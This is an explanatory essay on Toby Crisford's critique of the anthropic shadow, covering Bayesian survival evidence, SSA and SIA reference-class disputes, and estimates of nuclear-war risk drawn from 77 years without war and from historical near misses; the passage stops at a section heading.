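# Is humanity's survival evidence of low risk? Toby Crisford's argument applied to nuclear war and AI

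## Why Crisford thinks survival counts as ordinary evidence

The anthropic shadow is a proposed bias in estimates of humanity's extinction risk. People often estimate the risk of a rare disaster by counting how often it has happened and assuming it will continue at about the same rate. This method has a problem with extinction, because anyone alive to examine humanity's past will find no extinction in it, whether the danger was slight or enormous. Several writers have therefore concluded that the survival record, meaning the time in which a given catastrophe could have happened but did not, is poor evidence that the danger is small.

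Toby Crisford argued in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) that the anthropic shadow argument is mistaken and that survival counts as ordinary evidence. Taylor (2023), who also rejects the argument, puts it bluntly in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. It holds that getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war is evidence of nothing, because even if humanity had destroyed itself in 99 percent of possible worlds, anyone considering the evidence would be living in one of the others.

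### The claim of 2010

The name comes from *Anthropic Shadow*, a 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom. They wrote mainly about natural hazards such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. They included nuclear war and artificial intelligence in their list of threats to humanity's existence, but thought deep history was a poor source of statistics on dangers that people create.

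Ćirković and colleagues criticized the naive estimate, which takes per-period risk (the chance of a catastrophe in one unit of time, such as a year or a million years) directly from past frequency, without correcting for the fact that the estimator survived. They argued that this estimate is too low for any catastrophe that could have killed all observers, and that the error is larger for deadlier events. For events that nobody could survive, they wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates."

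Ćirković and colleagues applied this to particle colliders. The physicists Hut and Rees had argued in 1983 that colliders would not destroy the planet, since cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years and both are still here. They replied that the Earth's survival is not reassuring, because nobody could make the argument if the Earth had been destroyed.

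Judging the claim requires likelihoods and Bayesian updating. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds someone gave two hypotheses before seeing the evidence by the ratio of their likelihoods. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads one time in ten, and someone who thinks these equally probable tosses it ten times and gets no heads. The probability of this is 1 in 1,024 with a fair coin and about 35 in 100 with the weighted one, so the odds that the coin is weighted rise from 1 to 1 to about 357 to 1.

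### From a painted tile to a green sky

Crisford's doubts go back to September 2019, when he asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, what the reasoning behind the anthropic shadow was supposed to be. The forum's reference page, *Anthropic shadow*, describes the effect much as the 2010 paper does, saying that estimates of a risk go wrong because they implicitly take the existence of human observers as given. Crisford could not see why that should matter, and he offered a case in which nobody dies.

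Suppose you toss a coin a hundred times without knowing its chance of landing heads. Each time it lands heads, you toss a second coin, whose bias you do know. If the second coin also lands heads, you paint a blue marker red, and it stays red from then on. After the hundred tosses, the first coin has landed heads N times and the marker is still blue. What is the first coin's chance of landing heads?

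People who end up with a blue marker will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's true bias would produce, because runs with many heads tend to end in red. The anthropic shadow argument implies that they should therefore raise their estimate of the bias. Crisford argued that the right estimate is still N out of 100, whatever the marker's color. He asked what makes existing or not existing different from having a blue or red marker, and he says he did not get a good answer.

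In a later comment, Crisford explained his reasoning as a causal chain. The rate of catastrophes affects whether anyone is alive today only by affecting how many catastrophes happen. So a person who already knows how many catastrophes there were learns nothing more about the rate from being alive, much as someone who has read a rain gauge learns nothing more about last night's clouds from seeing wet pavement.

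The 2022 post turned this into a full argument. Crisford marked it "Extremely uncertain" and said there was a high chance he was missing something, because so many smart people accepted the anthropic shadow. That October, the post won $5,000 as one of seven runners-up among 341 entries in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The judges liked its step-by-step construction and suspected that the idea it attacked had little influence on real decisions about priorities. The prize shows that informed readers took the argument seriously, but not that they thought it was correct.

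The post's central example is a planet where a catastrophe strikes at random, at an unknown average rate. It kills nobody, but each time it strikes there is some chance that the sky turns permanently from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. The inhabitants could reason that planets with blue skies tend to have had fewer catastrophes than their true rate would suggest, and that since their own sky is blue, the danger must be greater than their records show.

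The premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. Crisford shows this by factoring the likelihood of what the inhabitants see (a certain number of catastrophes, and a blue sky) in two ways. In the first, it equals the chance of that number given the rate, times the chance of a blue sky given that number. Only the first factor depends on the rate, so the blue sky doesn't affect the estimate. In the second, it equals the chance of a blue sky given the rate, times the chance of that number given both the rate and the blue sky. The argument for a bias uses the chance of that number but leaves out the chance of a blue sky. A blue sky is more probable when catastrophes are rare, and including this lowers the estimate by exactly as much as correcting for the bias in the records raises it.

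The extinction case has the same structure, with "observers still exist" in place of "the sky is still blue." Anyone who defends the anthropic shadow has to explain why we can legitimately ignore the chance of survival in this one case. The obvious answer is that nobody could ever have observed the alternative, and most of the later dispute is about whether that is a good reason.

### How the two effects cancel

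The cancellation is easy to check in a model where catastrophes occur independently at a steady average rate r over a time T, and observers survive each one with probability Q. The number of catastrophes then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of such events, with mean rT. The number of fatal catastrophes has mean rT(1−Q), the number of survivable ones has mean rTQ, and the two numbers are independent.

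Observers are still there at time T only if there were no fatal catastrophes at all. The chance of that is

exp(−rT(1−Q)),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This falls as r rises, so survival is evidence for a low rate.

Every catastrophe in the survivors' records is one that they survived, so the number they find, k, is Poisson with mean rTQ. The chance of finding exactly k is

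exp(−rTQ) × (rTQ)ᵏ / k!

Taken alone, this expression is largest when r = k/(TQ). If Q is one in ten, that is ten times the naive estimate of k/T, and this difference is the full anthropic shadow.

But the evidence consists of both facts, survival and the count, so the likelihood of r is the product of the two expressions:

exp(−rT(1−Q)) × exp(−rTQ) × (rTQ)ᵏ / k! = Qᵏ × exp(−rT) × (rT)ᵏ / k!

Q remains only in the factor Qᵏ, which doesn't depend on the rate, so it cancels when the likelihood of one candidate rate is divided by that of another. The rest is the same likelihood as for k harmless events counted in time T, and it peaks at k/T, the naive estimate.

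The same result appears in the 2010 paper. In their more general model, Ćirković and colleagues suppose N occasions for disaster, a chance α of disaster on each, and a chance β that a disaster is lethal. They give the chance that observers exist and find k disasters in their past as the ordinary coin-tossing (binomial) probability in α, multiplied by (1−β)ᵏ. The factor for lethality again does not contain α. With a uniform prior, which they use, the most probable value of α is k/N, with no upward correction.

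All this assumes that survivors can count their past catastrophes correctly. Erosion wipes out old craters and ash layers, so a count based on them can be too low. Ćirković and colleagues treat this as a separate, more familiar problem, and it would affect the people under the blue sky just as much.

### The factor of 5.5

Despite this simple cancellation, the 2010 paper arrived at a definite number for the bias. In its worked example, a supervolcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, which struck Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, has a chance P = 0.5 of happening in a million years, and humanity has a chance Q = 0.1 of surviving one. Out of 200 planets with these odds, eruptions would strike 100 and leave survivors on 10. Together with the 100 planets that had no eruption, that makes 110 with people on them, and 10 of those 110 have an eruption in their past. Survivors therefore see eruptions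 with a frequency of 1/11, while the true chance is 1/2, which is 5.5 times as large. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people who estimate the danger from their own past will put it 5.5 times too low.

The arithmetic is right, but the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas, whose paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) reaches the same conclusion as Crisford's post, objects that it answers a different question from the risk analyst's. Someone who already knows that P is 1/2 and that life has survived should expect to find a past frequency of about 1/11. A risk analyst knows the frequency and has to estimate P. The chance of A given B generally differs from the chance of B given A, so the calculation doesn't justify multiplying the frequency by 5.5.

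If eleven periods of a million years include one eruption and end with survivors, we can compare the hypothesis that P is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11.

| Evidence | Chance if P = 1/2 | Chance if P = 1/11 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for P = 1/2 |
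| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for P = 1/11 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow: among survivors, a single eruption in eleven periods fits a chance of 1/2 better than it fits 1/11. But if P were 1/2, there would almost certainly be no survivors. Taking that into account, the evidence favors 1/11 by 72 to 1. We would get the same ratio if we compared these two probabilities of heads for a coin that had landed heads once in eleven tosses.

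Thomas compares the error to base-rate neglect, the mistake of reading a medical test without asking how probable the disease was beforehand. A negative result is good evidence of health, but a patient who was almost sure to be ill may still probably be ill. Similarly, a person who knows only that life has survived should already think eruptions very rare. Learning that there was one in eleven periods then raises the estimate a lot, but only to about 1/11, because it started near zero. If the person learns the frequency first, that alone puts the estimate at about 1/11, and learning of survival afterward doesn't change it. Thomas gives a similar example of a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. Once all the heads have been counted, the dog's silence provides no further evidence about the coin.

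For catastrophes that nobody survives, Q is zero and survivors must find a count of zero. Finding no extinctions in the records therefore adds no evidence beyond the survival term, which becomes exp(−rT). Survival can still be strong evidence. If the rate implies an average of three extinctions over the period, the chance of surviving it is only about 5 percent.

The naive estimate in this case is exactly zero, which is too low for any possible event. The 2010 claim is partly right here, but the problem isn't specific to extinction. The commenter trammell pointed out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum discussion that Rose (2024) opened, that people would underestimate the chance of rain in the same way if they relied on past frequency in a place where it had never rained. In both cases, the remedy is to start with a sensible prior and lower it the longer the event doesn't happen.

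### Where Crisford limits the argument

Crisford did find one way for the anthropic shadow to return, which requires a very large number of inhabited planets and a particular reference class, the set of observers from which we treat ourselves as randomly drawn. Crisford's introduction to the subject, *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?*, explains the two main rules for such reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were a random member of the reference class in the actual world. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that our existence favors hypotheses on which more observers exist. The shadow returns under SSA if the class contains only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. Crisford considered this choice of class arbitrary and hard even to define outside a toy model.

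The other limit, which matters more in practice, is in a footnote. The post opens by suggesting that one might estimate the risk of the next hundred years by counting past catastrophes, but the footnote restricts this to events for which there is no good reason to think "the base risk per century has changed much over time." The derivation above also assumes a constant rate, since it uses a single r for the whole of T. This assumption probably holds fairly well for supervolcanoes. If the rate has changed, survival is still evidence about the danger that people lived through, and the shadow still cancels, but using that past danger to estimate the coming century's requires a separate argument. This is a serious restriction for nuclear weapons, whose numbers and owners have changed repeatedly since 1945, and a more serious one for AI systems, which change from one year to the next.

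## Can survival be evidence if extinction could never be observed?

Crisford's cancellation works only if survival counts as evidence about the risk. There are two arguments that it doesn't. The first is that observers should treat their own existence as certain, because nobody ever observes their own nonexistence. The second is that if the universe is large enough to contain many inhabited planets, some observers will survive almost regardless of the risk.

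### Treating existence as certain

Jonas Moss replied first, in a comment under *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Moss agreed that Crisford's calculation is right from a "bird's-eye view," which includes the planets where the sky turned green as well as those where it stayed blue. But nobody sees anything from a dead planet, so Moss thought real observers need a "worm's-eye view," limited to histories that have someone in them.

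The two views use different likelihoods. Let p(k | r) be the chance of k catastrophes at rate r, and let Q again be the chance of surviving each one. From the bird's-eye view, the likelihood of r, given k catastrophes and survivors to count them, is

p(k | r) × Qᵏ.

The worm's-eye view divides this by S(r), the total chance of survival at that rate:

p(k | r) × Qᵏ / S(r).

Dividing by S(r) makes the chances of all the counts that survivors could find add up to 1. But S(r), the survival term from Crisford's argument, depends on the rate, so dividing by it brings back the full shadow. For catastrophes that nobody survives, the worm's-eye likelihood is 1 at every rate, and even a billion years of survival would be no evidence of safety.

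Moss supported this by imagining an observer outside the universe. Someone draws worlds at random, throws away any with a green sky, and shows the observer the first one with a blue sky. The observer should then correct for the selection. Crisford replied that our situation is very different, especially if there is only one world. The observer is sure to see a blue sky however dangerous the worlds are, but we had no such guarantee.

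Thomas draws the same distinction with a medical example. David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found some living centenarians whether or not it protects the heart. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. Neither case is exactly like ours, but if Earth is the only inhabited planet, ours is closer to the second.

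### Two guns

Crisford also answered with a game of Russian roulette. There are two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If it is right to treat your existence as certain, you have learned nothing about which gun you hold. Ordinary updating gives odds of 999 to 1 that it is the safer one.

Moss did not find it strange to say that you had learned nothing, so Crisford added a decision. You have to play a second round, and you may keep your gun or switch. Someone who has learned nothing should be indifferent, and would switch for a trivial reward. But a player who always keeps the gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, because survival depends almost entirely on the first pick. A player who always switches must fire the dangerous gun once, so their chance is about 1 in 1,000. An outsider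 betting on the two players would back the one who keeps the gun.

This persuaded Moss, who added a note to the original comment withdrawing its arguments. Moss now thought it incoherent to treat existence as certain when learning about the guns and then as uncertain when deciding whether to fire again. But Moss wanted to work with proper probabilities, which add up to 1, and was "still uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence."

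The first worry has a technical answer. Before the game, the chance of picking the safer gun and surviving is 0.4995, and the chance of picking the dangerous one and surviving is 0.0005. These add up to 0.5, so dividing both by 0.5 gives a survivor's probabilities, 0.999 for the safer gun and 0.001 for the dangerous one. The worm's-eye view instead divides each original figure by the chance of surviving that gun (0.999 or 0.001), which makes the two guns equally likely again. So survivors can take their survival as given and still learn from it, if they rescale all the hypotheses by the same number. The calculation also answers the second worry, because it requires only that the player could have died, not that anyone could observe non-existence.

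Will Howard had a similar change of mind in the forum discussion of Thomas's paper. In Howard's game, a player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies on drawing a red one. After many rounds, any survivor may choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent chance of death. Howard objected that survivors have never seen a red ball, so they will always draw again, even from a dangerous jar. After simulating the game, Howard withdrew the objection. Survivors with dangerous jars do make a mistake by drawing again, but there are few of them. If half the jars are 20 percent red and half are 1 percent red, then after 20 rounds survivors with safer jars outnumber those with dangerous jars by about 71 to 1.

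In these games, people who refuse to learn from survival make decisions that get them killed more often, which is a serious defect in a method for estimating risk. The games don't prove that existence is evidence, and Crisford acknowledged this about his own game.

Philosophers still disagree about the general principle. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, argues that if life is extremely rare, its existence supports theories on which many physical histories are real. Baxter acknowledges that this assumes life's existence is evidence, whereas opponents would take that existence as given. Crisford points out that these opponents would have to give up the common view that the physical constants' apparent fine-tuning for life is evidence of a multiverse, because if our existence should never surprise us, it can't be evidence of anything.

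### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas argues against the first reply without appealing to decisions. In his example, Jack belongs to the nth generation on Earth, where supervolcanoes threaten to end all life. Jill belongs to the nth generation on Mars, where there is no such threat, and has studied Earth's history thoroughly. Unlike Jack, she could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out life on Earth. If this difference matters, they should estimate the chance of an eruption differently.

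But Jack and Jill can share almost all their evidence. Both know how often eruptions have struck, that none was fatal, and that Jack and Jill both exist. The only difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill." Given the evidence they share, each could only be Jack or Jill, and the natural view is that these are equally likely whatever the chance of an eruption. So neither learns anything about volcanoes from finding out which one they are. Jack also had to look at the world to know that Earth had survived, because for all he knew beforehand, he might have been Jill.

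This is a strong reply to the idea that unobservable outcomes need special treatment, but it shows less about what estimate Jack and Jill should share. The number of people who ever live depends on Earth's eruptions, whichever of them is reasoning about it. Lukas Finnveden noted in the forum discussion that if both use SSA with a reference class that treats them alike, they will still agree with each other but may both be more pessimistic than someone who uses SIA. Thomas avoids this by holding that, in normal situations, we should match our expectations to the known chances without first asking how many people each outcome would produce.

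### Many inhabited planets

The second reply accepts that existence can be evidence but says that in a large universe it is very weak evidence. If each planet has a chance s of keeping its observers until some age T, and there are M such planets, the chance that at least one still has observers is

1 − (1 − s)ᴹ.

With a thousand planets, each with only a 1 percent chance of survival, the chance that at least one survives is 99.996 percent. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive a formula of the same form for the abundance of life. They conclude that the existence of observers rules out only hypotheses under which there would probably be no observers anywhere.

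The blogger Scott Alexander raised this point against Thomas. Most planets can't support life, yet it isn't surprising that we live on one that can. Perhaps it is equally unsurprising that we live on one that hasn't been destroyed.

However, we know that we are alive at age T, not only that somebody is. Under SSA, the chance of this is the share of our reference class that lives at age T. If the class contains only observers at age T, the share is 100 percent at any level of risk. Survival is then not evidence about the risk, so we have only the biased records, and the shadow applies in full. If the class also contains observers from earlier ages, the share at age T is smaller when the risk is high, because dangerous planets lose their later generations. Survival is then evidence of safety again.

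SIA gives no anthropic shadow, however many planets there are. It weights each hypothesis by the number of observers expected to be in our position if that hypothesis is true, which is the number of planets, M, times the chance that a planet survives to our age. M is the same at every level of risk, so it drops out. This leaves the same survival term as with a single planet, and so the same cancellation.

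### Wider classes and the doomsday argument

Wider reference classes also have a pessimistic implication, known as the doomsday argument. Taylor explains it in the post on SSA (also titled *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*). Suppose there will be either a billion humans in total or a trillion, with equal probability, and you find that you are number 45,639,104. Under SSA, the chance of having that number is one in a billion if the total is small and one in a trillion if it is large. The odds therefore move to 1,000 to 1 in favor of the smaller total, and so of an early end to humanity. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, notes in "The Doomsday Argument", a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, that SSA leads to this argument if the reference class includes all observers.

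Philip Trammell, the commenter who compared extinction with rain, gave a small example that separates this effect from the shadow. Each planet has one observer in period 1. Under the risky hypothesis, each planet then has an independent 50 percent chance of being destroyed, while under the safe hypothesis it has no chance of being destroyed. Each surviving planet has one observer in period 2. The two hypotheses start out equally probable.

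With two planets, SSA puts the probability of the risky hypothesis at 17/29, or 59 percent, for someone in period 1. (Trammell gives 5/8, but the weights in the example work out to 17/29.) The probability is above 50 percent because a larger share of observers live in period 1 if the risk is high. For someone in period 2, it falls to 7/19, or 37 percent. Under SIA, it falls from 50 percent in period 1 to 33 percent in period 2.

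The table extends the example to other numbers of planets and adds the narrow class that restores the shadow.

| Number of planets | SIA | SSA, all observers | SSA, only observers in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two | 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Very many | 33% | 40% | 50% |

*Probability of the risky hypothesis for someone in period 2.*

Survival leaves the probability of the risky hypothesis at its original 50 percent only in the bottom right corner, with a vast number of planets and the narrow class. The probabilities in the middle column also end up higher than under SIA, but Trammell argues that we shouldn't call this a shadow. With two planets, survival divides the odds of the risky hypothesis by 2.4 under SSA and by 2 under SIA, so it is stronger evidence of safety under SSA. The risky hypothesis still ends up more probable under SSA because its probability was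 higher before the update on survival, and some of the doomsday effect remains.

Crisford describes the result for wider classes as the naive estimate plus the doomsday argument. Suppose, in the steady-rate model, that there are very many planets with constant populations and that only catastrophes end their histories. If the class includes all observers, the likelihood gains an extra factor of r and peaks at (k + 1)/T instead of k/T, so the doomsday argument has the same effect as adding one catastrophe to the records. If there is one catastrophe on record and the chance of surviving each is one in ten, the estimate doubles, whereas the narrow class would multiply it by ten.

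Even this addition depends on every planet facing the same unknown risk. Finnveden pointed out that SSA and SIA agree again if risky and safe planets both exist in known proportions, and nearly agree if the reference class contains a large population whose size doesn't depend on our survival.

### Is the narrow class more arbitrary than the others?

Crisford notes that the narrow class is hard to define, because "the same point in history" might mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, 3.7 billion years after life begins, or 100,000 years after language appears. Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument because it depends so heavily on the choice of reference class, and Crisford argues that the anthropic shadow fails for the same reason.

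But the charge of arbitrariness applies more widely. Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, reports that there is no consensus on the right reference class, which might be as wide as all sentient beings or as narrow as people exactly identical to you. Lacki lists several authors who favor narrow classes, and they have good reason to, because the widest ones lead to extraordinary conclusions. The doomsday argument, Lacki observes, counts so heavily against enormous populations that if we discovered a galaxy-spanning civilization, we would have to conclude that scientists had faked the data. One commenter under Taylor's post proposed a "natural" narrow class, people who think about anthropic reasoning. Most of them began doing so after the Cold War, and a nuclear war would have destroyed many of their universities.

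A better objection is that the narrow class changes as time passes. Suppose that in Trammell's example there are very many planets, and someone in period 1 uses the class of observers in period 1. She gives the risky hypothesis 50 percent, and calculates that she should lower this to 33 percent if her planet survives. When it does survive, her class consists of observers in period 2, and using that class she returns to 50 percent, although the only thing that has happened is the survival she had already accounted for. Taylor had a similar worry about a class limited to people living after the invention of nuclear weapons. People who used that class would ignore the Cold War they had survived but learn from any later one.

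Brewer and colleagues offer a more general rule, that the reference class must include everything the question covers. To estimate what share of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh, you have to reason as a random member of a group that includes everyone there. They argue that enlarging the class further doesn't affect the conclusion. They support this with informal arguments and leave a formal theory for later. If the rule is right, it excludes the narrow class, because a question about how many planets survive from one period to the next requires a class that covers both periods. But they accept the doomsday argument's penalty on large populations, which they consider mild.

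Someone who wants to avoid the doomsday argument as well can adopt SIA, and *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that no other view escapes it. But SIA faces the presumptuous philosopher problem. It favors theories with more observers so strongly that, in Lacki's illustration, it could give odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 for a large universe over a small one before anyone had looked through a telescope. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen also presents a second doomsday argument, based on assumptions about our present period of history, which he thinks holds even if the original fails. People can therefore reject the anthropic shadow and still have anthropic reasons to expect a short future, but those reasons don't depend on ignoring the survival record.

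## What eighty years without nuclear war show, and what near misses add

Crisford applied his argument to nuclear war in August 2022, in a comment on *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a forum post by Ember Reed. Reed had argued that decades without a nuclear war give us little evidence about the danger, because such a war would leave few people to look back on it. Crisford replied that a long period without one is "strong Bayesian evidence that the catastrophe rate is low" under "pretty much whatever method of anthropic reasoning you favour."

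Crisford is more careful in his own post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, where he admits that the shadow returns if there are very many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in history. Reed assumes nearly the same thing, with an unlimited number of worlds and a reference class of people alive in the 2020s whose worlds matched ours until the first nuclear test in July 1945. So Crisford's comment claims too much about anthropic methods. Whether he is right to call the evidence strong depends on which rates we compare.

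### What 77 years can rule out

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. War between two nuclear powers became possible when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 77 years ago. If the annual risk of nuclear war has been a constant p, the chance of getting through those years without one is (1 − p)⁷⁷.

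| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record favors an annual risk of 0.1 percent over one of 5 percent by 48 to 1, which is strong evidence by most standards. But it favors 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only 2 to 1, and it barely distinguishes 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent. At 1 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be 63 percent, compared with about 10 percent at 0.1 percent a year. Crisford is therefore right to call the evidence strong if a low rate means anything below a few percent a year, but not if it means a rate we could live with comfortably.

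*Anthropics made easy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Bayes' rule to argue that our survival raises the chance that the Cold War was safe, because survival was more likely in a safe Cold War than in a dangerous one. The post is a response to some people's feeling that the record can't tell us anything, since anyone discussing the Cold War must have survived it.

Taylor's post on SSA gives a numerical example, assuming a single inhabited planet. A Cold War has either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start. A billion people live before it, and another billion live afterward if humanity survives. Before you know when you live, the 99 percent hypothesis has a probability of 50 percent under SSA and 43.6 percent under SIA, which gives it less weight because dangerous worlds contain fewer people on average. Once you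 learn that you live after the Cold War, its probability falls to 1.1 percent under both rules. They agree because every world that still fits the evidence has the same 2 billion people, so SIA weights them equally.

The two rules agree regardless of Taylor's figures, but the size of the drop depends on them. A 99 percent chance of extinction over about 45 years is roughly 10 percent a year, which the record would rule out on any reasonable view. If the dangerous Cold War had instead carried a 50 percent risk, the probability that the Cold War was the dangerous kind would fall only from 50 to 36 percent.

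How much the record should change our estimate of the risk also depends on how sure we were beforehand. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone in October 1962 who thinks the Cuban missile crisis had a 25 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war and expects about four such crises a century, which makes the risk 1 percent a year. After 62 years without a nuclear war, the estimate drops to 0.637 percent if this person had thought the true figure could be anything from zero to about 5 percent, but only to 0.986 percent if they had been almost certain of 1 percent. Dynomight thinks the politics of nuclear war are too complicated for anyone to be that certain, and so recommends a modest reduction.

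Dynomight also thinks that arguments about survival are really arguments about this kind of certainty. Suppose a dinner guest survives being made to fire a revolver at their own head. If the guest knew only that each gun at the party was either full or empty, they now know that this one is empty. But if they already knew that every gun had bullets in half its chambers, surviving tells them nothing new about the risk. The same reasoning would apply to drawing marbles from a bag, so the danger of death makes no difference. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. On the view that we should treat our existence as certain, survival would teach us nothing even if we began with no idea of the risk.

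### Four coin flips

Reed's case rests on near misses. In September 1980, a worker dropped a wrench in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. According to the nuclear security organization NTI, it fell 70 feet and caused a leak, and rocket fuel spread through the silo. The missile eventually exploded and threw its warhead into a ditch 200 yards away, but the warhead did not detonate. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed in North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute and landed in a tree, and only one of its four safety mechanisms, a switch, kept it from detonating.

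The outcomes of the other two incidents depended on human decisions. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American forces trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 and fired on it. The temperature on board had reached 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, carbon dioxide was building up, and the crew did not know whether war had already begun. One officer, Vasili Arkhipov, opposed firing the submarine's nuclear torpedo, and the crew did not fire it. In January 1995, a Norwegian-American research rocket looked like a nuclear missile heading for Russia, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate.

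*Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* (Reed 2022), the paper version of the forum post, treats each of the four near misses as a coin flip, since nobody knows the real chances. The probability that all four would end safely is then 6.25 percent. To allow for the many other accidents and for deliberate war, Reed then supposes that a nuclear catastrophe before 2020 was 95 percent likely.

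Reed explains why nuclear war didn't happen by borrowing an argument from the debate about whether God designed the universe. The universe's physical constants seem finely tuned for life, but if there are many universes with different constants, some will suit life by chance, and living things will find themselves in those. Similarly, if there are many versions of Earth, some will have come through every near miss by luck, and most people alive today will be living on them. Reed concludes that we can't learn from the record whether nuclear deterrence works, because most people studying the record will be in worlds where deterrence appears to have worked.

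Crisford answered that the argument fails even when near misses are included. He said it was "never guaranteed that observers would survive until now," so their survival is evidence of a low rate. Reed replied that with enough worlds, survival is guaranteed somewhere. This repeats the many-planets argument and has the same weakness, because we know that our own world survived, not only that some world did.

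The assumption that each of the four incidents had a 50 percent chance of leading to war is also open to revision. If each had only a 5 percent chance, the probability of escaping all four would be 81 percent, compared with about 6 percent under the original assumption. The absence of war therefore favors the 5 percent estimate by 13 to 1. Someone with no other information about the incidents should conclude that each was probably less likely than a coin flip to lead to war.

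A commenter under *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* suggested a test of Reed's explanation. A bomb that exploded by accident in rural North Carolina would not have reduced the world's population much unless it had started a war. So if accidents with nuclear weapons usually caused nuclear detonations, we should expect to find at least one in our past that the authorities recognized as accidental, but there has never been one on American soil. Reed suspects that the United States would have blamed the Soviet Union and retaliated, but admits being bothered by the question throughout the project. A simpler explanation is that the safety mechanisms, though some were poor, made a detonation unlikely.

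### What counting near misses adds

Julia Galef, host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, raised the same difficulty in a conversation with the philosopher Toby Ord in December 2021. Taking the near misses one at a time, she would have given many of them about a 25 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. Together, those estimates made the absence of war very surprising, so she doubted her ability to judge such cases. Ord agreed that large totals suggest something has gone wrong, and added that people have written very little about how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcomes we know.

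A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when near misses should make us more worried. Let the annual risk be the number of near misses per year times the chance that one escalates to war. Suppose there were n near misses in 77 years and none escalated. If we start with a uniform prior, which treats every chance of escalation from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, our estimate of that chance becomes 1/(n + 2). The annual risk is then

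(n/77) × 1/(n + 2).

With 10 near misses, this is 1.1 percent. The table compares this result with those from two other starting points. In one, we begin with a guess of 10 percent, held about as firmly as if we had already seen ten incidents, one of which escalated. In the other, we know the chance is 25 percent.

| Near misses in 77 years | Uniform prior | Initial guess of 10% | Known to be 25% |
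|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 9.7% |

*Estimated annual risk of nuclear war from near misses.*

With the uniform prior, the number of near misses barely changes the estimated risk. Each additional near miss suggests that they happen more often but are less likely to escalate, and the two effects nearly cancel. The estimate can never exceed 1/77, or 1.3 percent. If we already have reason to think that near misses seldom escalate, finding more of them raises the estimate. If we know how dangerous each one was, the estimate rises in proportion to their number.

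So a list of near misses is alarming only to the extent that we know how close they came, from evidence other than the fact that they all ended well. Even with such evidence, the luck required can be hard to believe. If each near miss had a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 6 percent for ten near misses and about 1 in 5,600 for thirty. Galef was right to question her figures before accepting that much luck.

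Most of the available figures are guesses made afterward, which are reasons for concern but not measurements of the risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Close Calls*, one contributor puts the chance at about 25 percent in the submarine incident, because two of the three officers agreed to use the weapon. Another notes that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, remembered his decision as 50/50.

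The incidents also differ widely in how many steps separated them from war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a faulty alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin sent pilots to their nuclear-armed interceptors. *Nuclear close calls*, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, reports that they "fully believed that a nuclear war was starting." An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights. The intruder that had set off the alert was a bear. But the planes were interceptors, and Sagan worried that one of them might shoot down an American bomber by mistake. Even then, several more things would have had to go wrong to cause a nuclear war.

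Better estimates would have to come from studying the steps that could lead to disaster. Engineers estimate the failure rate of a reactor design that has never failed by working out which sequences of events would make it fail and how likely each step is. Martin Hellman, who has applied this kind of risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, argues that it can extract more from the available data than the absence of a war would suggest. For the North Carolina bomb, this would mean finding out how often that type of switch failed in other accidents and in tests. Such evidence could justify a high estimate of the danger in a particular near miss. The safe outcome would then do little to lower that estimate, just as 62 quiet years did little to move Dynomight's nearly certain observer.

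### Most nuclear wars would leave witnesses

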